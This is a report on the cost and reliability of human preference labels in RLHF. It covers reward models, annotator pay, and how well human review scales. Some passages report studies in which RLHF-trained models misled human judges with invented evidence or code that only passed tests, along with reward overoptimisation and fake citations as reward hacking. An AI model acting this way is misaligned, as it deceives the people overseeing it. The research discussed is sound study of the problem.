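# Human preference labels and compute in post-training: cost, annotator error and adversarial annotators

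## Preference labels and where they enter post-training

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt someone judged better. AI developers collect these labels in large numbers to train language models. Annotators, also called raters or labellers, supply the labels and are usually contractors working from written instructions.

Preference labels enter late in a language model's training. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers call all the training after that post-training, and use it to shape how the model answers and acts. It is needed because a good predictor of text is not automatically a good assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective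 from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making models larger does not by itself close the gap.

Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which earlier researchers had tried on simulated robots and Atari games and then on text summaries. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and trained its model GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained another model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Third, OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts to train the language model, known as the policy, to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

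Annotators did no labelling in that third step. Users had supplied the prompts, and the rest was compute (the processing, mostly on GPUs or similar chips, used to train or run models). So even early RLHF combined a fairly small number of human judgments with a larger amount of computation based on them.

OpenAI named the resulting model InstructGPT, and its evaluations supported paying for such judgments. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from the contractors' written examples, but InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons against a baseline trained on written examples alone, so the preference labels contributed too. Labellers who had produced none of the training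 data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and it would be an overstatement to call those "human values" in general. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its programming interface.

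### Project Lily

Human rating continued after that first generation of models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation that drew on leaked internal documents, reports that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. The contractor sees a user's prompt without the username, but sometimes with a summary of what that person has used ChatGPT for before. The contractor briefly summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated. *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) adds that each prompt has four answers. The contractor marks at least three passages in each answer, explains what is good or bad about them, and scores the answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

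In an invented example, a user writes, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of scuffed paint. Write a short email asking for it back." Answer A is a firm email of five sentences. Answer B contains much the same email, but opens by congratulating the user on standing up for themselves and uses emojis throughout. The contractor gives A a 6 and B a 4.

That verdict depends heavily on the instructions. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the prompt and whether the answer contains condescension, flattery, too many emojis or any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal life. They do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. A 6 from Project Lily is therefore mainly evidence that an answer addressed the request in the right tone, and only weak evidence that it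 is true. One reviewer also complained that the rules keep changing and often contradict each other. If so, two careful reviewers, or one reviewer in different months, could score the same answer differently.

Lily is one of several projects. Some of OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Other developers also use human reviewers, including Anthropic, which confirmed that it does so for users who switch the relevant setting on (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

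Scores out of seven are easy to convert into preference labels. The contractor gave A a 6 and B a 4 for the same prompt, which implies that they prefer A to B. Four scored answers give six such pairs, or fewer if some scores are equal. The conversion discards the size of the difference, so a 7 against a 2 gives the same label as a 5 against a 4. But a strict annotator who never gives more than a 5 and a generous one who never gives less can still agree on which answer is better. From here on, this report follows the landlord label through published methods, which may differ from OpenAI's present ones.

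### The reward model

Training a policy requires evaluating far more answers than annotators could read, so a reward model scores them instead. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, called the score or reward. Developers usually build it from a language model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) took a language model with nine billion parameters and replaced its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token, with a small component that turns the same state into one number. That component starts with random values, so the first scores are meaningless.

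The difficulty is that the annotator's label contains no target score. It contains only an order, A above B. To learn scores from orders, developers need an assumption that connects the two, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

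Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the chance of preferring A is 50%. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, then exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the chance is 1/1.33, or 75%. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance, so a reward of 3.7 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

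Under this model, when the scores differ by 1.1, one label in four should favour B even if the annotators are doing their job properly, so a single label for the lower-scoring answer does not prove that the annotator made a mistake. Asghari and colleagues built this variation into their experiments by simulating the human annotator. A large reward model trained on real human feedback computed the probability for each pair, and the program then drew the choice at random with those odds.

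Training adjusts the reward model until the labels it has seen become as probable as possible. In the usual form, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

The sum runs over all N labels, ln is the natural logarithm, and r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores that the reward model currently gives to the answer the annotator picked and to the other one. The expression in square brackets is just the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice that the annotator made. (Asghari and colleagues write the update as a step up the slope of the log-probability, which amounts to a step down the slope of this loss.)

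In the example of the landlord's email, the untrained reward model might give A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. It would then assign a 43% probability to the contractor's actual choice, and this label would add 0.85 to the loss. Training slightly raises A's score and lowers B's. Because the same network scores every answer, this also shifts the scores of other answers with similar features, such as other emails cluttered with emojis. After many thousands of labels, A might score 1.1 higher than B, and this label would then add only 0.29 to the loss.

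If the contractor had clicked on the wrong answer, the label in favour of B would contribute 1.39 to the loss, because A is ahead by 1.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.25 (one minus the 75% probability) for a label that agrees with the model, and 0.75 in the opposite direction for a label that contradicts it. One reversed label therefore cancels three correct ones at this score difference. The loss is the same whether a surprising label is informative or wrong.

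### The policy update

Once the reward model is ready, the policy begins to practise. It receives a prompt, perhaps one that no annotator has ever seen, and writes an answer; the reward model scores the answer; and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. The version in Asghari and colleagues is easier to follow because it works on pairs. The policy writes two answers, Y and Z, and each step combines two terms:

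change in policy = (P(Y preferred to Z) − 1/2) × (direction that makes Y more probable) − β × (direction that leads away from the anchor)

If the reward model gives Y a 75% chance of winning, the first bracket equals +0.25 and the policy becomes somewhat more likely to write answers like Y. The algorithm then processes the same pair in reverse order, which gives −0.25 and makes Z less likely. If the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance, the bracket and the first term are both zero. The second term holds the policy close to the anchor, which is a slow-moving average of the policy's own recent parameters, and the number β sets how strongly it does so. Without some restraint of this kind, a policy can drift towards strange answers that happen to score well but are far from anything the annotators compared.

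The contractor's verdict on the landlord email changed a few scores in the reward model. Those scores changed the policy, which now writes slightly plainer emails to people who have never heard of Project Lily. A label is worth paying for because it affects emails other than the one the contractor judged, but a mistaken label affects them in the same way.

Developers also have to decide when to collect the labels. The simplest method, offline RLHF, collects them all at the start, on answers from the untrained policy. As the policy changes during training, the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike those it learned from. Periodic RLHF collects new labels at intervals. Asghari and colleagues did this after every 25,600 choices, each time training a fresh reward model and a fresh policy on all the labels gathered so far. Shorter intervals get better results from the labels but take more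 compute, because each interval adds another full round of training. Online RLHF avoids the restarts by making small updates to both models after each batch, which in the same study was 64 prompts.

### Training without a reward model or without annotators

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen copy of the policy made before DPO training. These scores go into the loss given above, and training on that loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

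DPO saves compute and a good deal of engineering, but it needs the same labels and is affected by any flaws in them. It may also give worse results. When Asghari and colleagues updated a policy without a reward model, their best result was somewhat better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than their online method, which uses a reward model. This finding comes from one set-up with simulated annotators, and other teams have reported more promising results from direct updates.

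Other methods replace the human annotator. AI feedback consists of preference labels or ratings that a model produces, often by following written principles. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as running a program against a test suite or comparing a sum with its known answer. Where they work, both methods replace spending on human time with spending on compute. An automatic check can establish whether code runs, but not whether an email to a landlord is too fawning.

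A developer with a fixed budget must therefore decide, at nearly every stage of post-training, how much to spend on human labels and how much on compute. If each label costs c, buying n of them leaves the budget minus n × c for compute, which can go into a larger reward model, more training for the policy, or AI feedback. With perfect labels, the developer would only need to balance the two so that another dollar spent on either did equal good. But some fraction of real labels, the flip rate ε, are the reverse of the correct one, and annotators may produce them through haste, confusion or bad faith. The developer could therefore also spend that dollar on a second opinion on an existing label, or on compute to find out which existing labels to distrust.

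## What human labels and compute each cost

Whether labels or compute cost more depends on which costs are counted. The price per label is what a developer pays for one preference label, including the cut of the vendor that recruits and manages the annotators. Total spending on human data also covers example answers, test questions, grading criteria and anything else that people write or check for a model. The final training run produces the released model, from next-token prediction through post-training. Research compute includes that run and everything that led up to it, such as small experiments, training text generated by other models, and unreleased models.

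### Early figures

In one of the earliest comparisons, human labels and compute cost similar amounts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games by showing contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which they preferred. A contractor needed three to five seconds for a typical pair. In a footnote, the researchers priced 5,000 labels at about $36, or 0.7 cents each, based on five hours' work at the US minimum wage. They trained on a rented machine with a single GPU, which cost about $700 a month, or about $25 a day.

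The $36 covers only notional wages, not the work of finding contractors and explaining the task to them, and the $25 covers only one run. Christiano and colleagues had already cut the human feedback needed by a factor of about a thousand by training a reward model, and they judged that further cuts would bring diminishing returns. The comparison still supports that judgment, because halving the number of labels would have saved $18 out of $61.

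Labels for language models cost more, partly because comparing two emails takes longer than four seconds. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. The largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the imitation step and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. Collecting the data and training InstructGPT, including experiments, cost OpenAI a fraction of what it had spent on GPT-3.

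Turning operations into dollars takes some assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = operations / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. They put the peak speed of an Nvidia H800 chip at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 10% utilisation and $2 an hour, both plausible under their assumptions, InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days would take about 14,600 chip-hours and cost about $29,000. OpenAI had older chips in 2022 and may well have paid several times that.

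OpenAI's contractors produced about 33,000 rankings, each covering four to nine answers. At 88 cents each, the rankings would have cost as much as the $29,000 run. At $15 an hour, that is three and a half minutes of work per ranking, or about eleven if the compute cost three times as much. On these rough numbers, the labels and the run that used them probably cost similar amounts, and both cost little compared with GPT-3. OpenAI still had only one contractor label most comparisons because of the cost.

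InstructGPT also shows that the price per label depends on what counts as a label. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 rankings yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million preference labels. The price per ranking is therefore at least six times the price per pair. But each pair is worth less than an independent label, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it learned quirks of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones) after a single pass over the data.

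Meta bought labels on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected for its chat model, and 27,540 written example answers. Meta stopped buying written answers after finding that the model's outputs were often as good as the annotators' writing, and put more of its annotation effort into comparisons. It collected these in weekly batches, and had to keep buying them so that the reward model kept up with the changing policy.

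Outside estimates of the price of a human preference label range from 30 cents to $20. *The state of post-training in 2025*, an article in the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts it at $5 to $20, which would bring the total for Meta's Llama 2 comparisons to between $7 million and $28 million. But the same article guesses that all of Llama 2's post-training cost $10 million to $20 million. If that is right, the average label cost at most about $14, even if Meta spent money on nothing else. A personal blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, assumes 30 to 67 cents per label, or less than $1 million in total, before project management and quality control. A price in dollars is more believable than one in cents, because Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers and graded how strongly they preferred one, in conversations that averaged nearly four turns.

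The number of labels doesn't determine the total cost either. Interconnects estimates that post-training for Llama 3.1, a year later, cost more than $50 million with a similar amount of preference data. Part of the extra money went to a team of about 200 people and to larger models.

### The case that human data costs more

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zhu and Kang argued that human data had come to cost more than compute. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of major data vendors, which organise annotators and sell their work to AI developers, and compared the total with the reported compute costs of the final training runs for leading models of that year. The vendors included Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The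 vendors' combined revenues were 3.1 times the combined compute costs.

They supported this total with figures for two models. MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, used about 140,000 training items and $500,000 of compute. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used 600 items and $360 of compute. Zhu and Kang priced the human work at about $100 an item for both models. In the table below, the break-even price is the compute cost divided by the number of items. Above that price, the human work costs more than the compute.

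| Case | Compute | Items | Price per item | Human cost ÷ compute | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game (2017) | $25 | 5,000 | $0.007 | 1.4 | $0.005 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $100 (assumed) | 167 | $0.60 |
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $100 (assumed) | 28 | $3.57 |

Zhu and Kang point out that if their price were ten times too high, human data would still cost about 3 times as much as compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. This is a fair defence if people wrote the items, since few experts would write and check a hard problem for $3.57, let alone 60 cents. But the MiniMax-M1 estimate is explicitly what the data would cost if humans had labelled it, "as opposed to being distilled from another model", so the ratio of 28 compares a real compute cost with a hypothetical labour cost. Where a developer takes questions from an existing collection,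 or has a model write them, the human cost per item may be close to zero, which a tenfold margin of error doesn't cover.

The items also differ from the label on the landlord's email. They are tasks for training with verifiable rewards, so a policy can attempt each one many times, whereas a preference label applies to two particular answers.

The market-wide ratio has a similar problem. A vendor's revenue includes written answers, test questions and evaluations of finished models as well as preference labels, and it comes from all the vendor's customers, including any uninvolved in the six models. It also leaves out annotators whom developers employ directly. So the ratio of 3.1 may overstate or understate what the six developers spent on human data, and it doesn't measure spending on preference labels alone.

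Zhu and Kang's growth figures need even more caution. They report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute much of the 88-fold growth to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so adding roughly $100 million at Mercor could not have multiplied the total across vendors by 88 unless the others had earned almost nothing in 2023. The figure looks more like an average of firms' growth rates, in which one tiny firm counts as much as Scale AI. Zhu and Kang did not expect such growth to continue.

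### Which compute to count

The most important choice in Zhu and Kang's argument is to count only final training runs in the denominator, as they acknowledge. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, they examined two Chinese developers that had disclosed their research compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the size of its models, and matched spending to models released one quarter later. Final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

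These estimates have wide margins of error. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model whose compute might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Still, final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies.

If those shares held across the industry, a data bill of 3.1 times final-run compute would equal 30% to 70% of research compute. As a cruder check, if OpenAI had bought everything Scale AI sold in 2024, the bill would have been 17% of what OpenAI spent on research compute. Human data in 2024 therefore probably cost more than the final runs but less than all the compute developers paid for.

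Comparing spending on all human data with the compute cost of final runs alone is also lopsided. Vendors' revenues include data that developers bought for experiments or later discarded, while the compute figure excludes experiments and failed runs. A fair comparison would include trial and error in both figures or in neither. The narrower compute figure is useful for a company copying a recipe that others have worked out, because it can skip much of the experimentation but still needs the data.

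Even the final run's compute is too broad a comparison for a developer dividing a post-training budget, because most of it traditionally went on next-token prediction. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3. Labels look more expensive when compared only with post-training compute, at least for chat models of that generation. Post-training has since taken a larger share of compute, which narrows the gap. Interconnects estimated at the start of 2025 that post-training methods could account for 40% or more of the compute in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

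People also cite a much larger ratio. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated that paying people to write the training datasets of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Their estimate supports an argument about what developers owe to the writers of books, articles and code, and doesn't measure what developers spend on annotators.

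### Prices in late 2026

Pay for this work now varies more than tenfold. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks vendors' public job boards, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 an hour at a vendor called Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an advertised rate of $400 for civil rights attorneys. For less specialised work, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on professionals who train AI, describes an advert for copywriting starting at $45 an hour.

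An advertised rate does not guarantee steady income. A former content marketer, called Katya in the report, took a job through Mercor. The project paused after two days, and a few days later Katya learned that it was over.

Developers pay more for an hour of labelling than the worker earns. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises a financial document from Mercor's fundraising period that the technology publication The Information obtained. Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that ratio, a customer pays about $67 for an hour that earns a contractor $45.

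Those rates give a rough price for a label in the landlord's email example. Suppose a contractor on $45 an hour spends 20 minutes marking passages in ChatGPT's four answers and scoring them. The developer pays about $22 for the task, or a little under $4 for each of the six pairs. A specialist on $300 an hour would raise the price per pair to about $25. These two prices fall just below and just above Interconnects' range of $5 to $20.

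Some of the labels a developer buys are unusable, which raises the price of each usable one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a fairly small contract for preference data, which costs about $500,000 and has weekly deliveries for six weeks. The first weeks are spent calibrating the work, and the developer can expect to discard more of those early batches. If it pays $4 per label and discards a third of them all, each usable label costs $6. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model.

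The vendors have become large businesses. By June 2026, Mercor was earning revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, according to 茄子. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) cites the company's own figure for August, when it paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. The two figures are consistent if contractors receive about two-thirds of revenue, which would be $3.7 million a day. Scale AI expected $2 billion in sales for 2025, more than double its 2024 revenue, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote.

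Investors expect data vendors to keep growing. In July 2026 Mercor was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous year (Nieva, 2026, *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*). Snorkel AI, a smaller provider, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). But spending on compute has also been rising, so the vendors' growth alone doesn't show that human data now takes a larger share of developers' budgets.

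A growing part of this money pays people to write tests for chatbots rather than compare their answers. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging any answer. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. 凤凰网 traces the change to a worry, more than a year earlier, that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful, except in software, where automatic checks work. Developers have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write comparable tests for work such as financial analysis and advertising copy.

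Zhu and Kang's $100 an item looks low for this kind of work. Three hours at $45 an hour costs the developer about $200 including the vendor's share, and three hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost about $1,800. But the developer gets more use out of each item, because it can apply one list of criteria to every answer the policy writes to that question, usually by having another model do the grading. Over 1,000 answers, a $200 task costs 20 cents an answer plus the compute for grading.

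Some annotators are still hired to give simple ratings. Katya's next job through Mercor was to read chatbot conversations and judge whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

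## Why human rating scales more slowly than compute

A developer that rents ten times as many chips gets roughly ten times as much computing work. Human rating may be harder to scale, for five reasons: reading takes time, large workforces are hard to run, labels go out of date, better models write answers that fewer people can judge, and each extra label adds less than the one before. The evidence for some of these reasons is much better than for others.

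### Reading time

Suppose a developer wants one million comparisons and each takes three minutes. That is 50,000 hours of work, or five weeks for 500 people working 20 hours a week.

A reward model running on 100 H800 chips could score the same two million answers in about an hour. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with nine billion parameters needs 1.8 × 10^13 operations to score a prompt and answer totalling 1,000 tokens. At 10% utilisation, one H800 would take about 0.18 seconds per score, or about 100 hours for all two million. But the scores only predict what annotators would prefer, based on existing labels, so they don't replace the million new judgments.

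Reading time is a weak constraint on short comparisons because more people can be hired. Ten thousand contractors would finish the million comparisons in five hours each. Some of OpenAI's projects can already involve that many people, and Mercor alone pays 30,000 people.

Harder judgments take much longer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), contractors reviewed code that ChatGPT had written, and the median review took about 50 minutes. If that were also the average, a million reviews would take about 830,000 hours. At 20 hours a week each, 500 people would need more than a year and a half. Ten thousand people would need about four weeks, if the developer could find that many who were able to do the work.

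### Running a larger workforce

Extra annotators help only if they judge about as well as the existing ones. The developer has to find, test and train them, then check that they all apply the instructions in the same way. OpenAI did this for 40 contractors when it built InstructGPT. A developer with ten thousand would have to tell all of them about every change to the instructions, and some would keep using the old version. A bigger workforce also makes it harder to notice annotators who guess or paste in a chatbot's verdict.

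Assigning tasks to the right people also gets harder. McAleese and colleagues let their contractors decline tasks, but the contractors declined only 4%, typically because a task was broken or not in English. Some accepted tasks that required knowledge they clearly lacked, for example of a particular Python library. Developers can't rely on annotators to decline tasks they aren't qualified for, so they need to know in advance which tasks each annotator can judge.

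However, much of this cost is fixed. Once a vendor has written a screening test, it can give the test to another thousand applicants fairly cheaply and offer those who pass to its next customer. A large pool may even raise quality by making it easier to find a specialist in an obscure subject. The premise is plausible, but it is based more on how organisations usually behave than on experiments that vary the size of the workforce and measure label quality.

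### Labels on old answers

In a year, the firm email to the landlord will still be better than the effusive one, so the contractor's label will still be correct, but the policy may no longer write emails like either of them. Suppose every labelled email fell somewhere between effusive and firm, and annotators always preferred the firmer one. The reward model might learn that firmer is always better, and the policy might then learn to write threatening emails. The labels wouldn't correct this mistake, because no annotator ever compared a threatening email with a firm one.

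*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), another OpenAI study, measured this kind of failure. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could check whether a policy was really improving.

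They tracked how far each policy had moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained policy gives every answer the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two differ. Writing d for its square root, they found that reinforcement learning changed the gold score by approximately

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the reward model becomes a worse guide as the policy moves away. Now suppose that the developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds, collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model before each. Every round covers d/k, and adding up the rounds gives

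R = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

Fresh labels therefore add β × d × ln k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × β × d, and so does going from two to four. The benefit is larger for policies that move further from where they started. These gains are calculated rather than measured experimentally. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short. The formula also leaves α unchanged, so fresh labels don't remove the losses from plain noise in the reward model's scores.

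When labels are collected in rounds, extra staff can shorten the calendar time only so far. Asghari and colleagues used batches of 64 choices for online RLHF. At that size, 200,000 choices make 3,125 batches, and each batch has to wait for the update from the previous one. If real annotators took three minutes per batch, the run would last at least six and a half days, working around the clock. Having more than 64 annotators at a time would not shorten it, because each batch has only 64 choices. The study used simulated annotators, so it did not face this delay.

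Old labels keep some of their value, and periodic RLHF still uses them. A developer can also update less often, as Meta did with its weekly batches for Llama 2, or keep the policy closer to the answers that annotators have seen. Staleness is mainly a problem for developers that want to train the policy far from its starting point.

### Answers that are hard to judge

As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to find. To test reviewers on known bugs, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and look things up, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code.

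The researchers attribute most of this to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, and some bugs were difficult. The inserted bugs were also harder to spot than the model's natural mistakes, so annotators miss less in ordinary work than this result suggests. However, the models reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial complaints than people did.

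The same study ran CriticGPT on answers from real ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code, that one annotator had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who could see its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When second annotators rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The gap suggests that a second unaided reader would have missed many problems, though the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, not all "flawless" answers.

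Training on human judgments might also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that small models gave before and after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and could see the model's argument for one of the answers. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

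| Task and training reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' real accuracy. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they were not putting in less effort. After RLHF, the reading model invented more persuasive evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests the students tried.

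Later work casts doubt on this explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was not given the story, had no good way to recognise one. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

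They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Cuts also affected about a third of the problems in the programming experiment, but nobody knows how much of that result they explain. Wen's team replied that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design, although the paper hadn't mentioned it. That defence is partly convincing for the reward model, since real annotators often don't read long source documents, but it is harder to see why a developer would hide most of the story from the policy.

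Wen and colleagues therefore offer weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead annotators, but better evidence that hurried annotators make many mistakes. Even before RLHF, their evaluators got more than 40% of the reading questions wrong, when guessing would have got 50% wrong. The evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

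Two studies found similar problems outside RLHF. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

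Some of these misses happen because nobody does checks that a competent person could do. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this expensive step. A developer could pay annotators to open every citation, but reading time would again be a problem, charged at a specialist's hourly rate if the sources were technical.

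Another response is to divide the judging among specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to do this for tasks that no single expert can assess. Each specialist supplies only a complementary label, which rules out one option as wrong. The method then estimates how often an AI system is right by combining many of these labels with a few ordinary ones. It suits questions with a fixed list of options better than long reports, where a mistake may lie in how the parts fit together.

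Some judgments don't get harder as models improve. For example, someone who can tell that an email to a landlord is too fawning will still be able to tell when a more capable model writes it.

### Diminishing returns

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more labels improved all the reward models, and the policies trained against them reached higher gold scores. Compute didn't substitute for labels. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, while a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

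Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimated how the benefit shrinks. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of those labels. They then sampled up to 8,192 answers per test prompt and let the small model pick its favourite. The best quality they could reach this way grew roughly in line with

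√(ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 improves quality by a certain amount, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 improves it by only 88% as much, although it takes 90,000 extra labels instead of 9,000.

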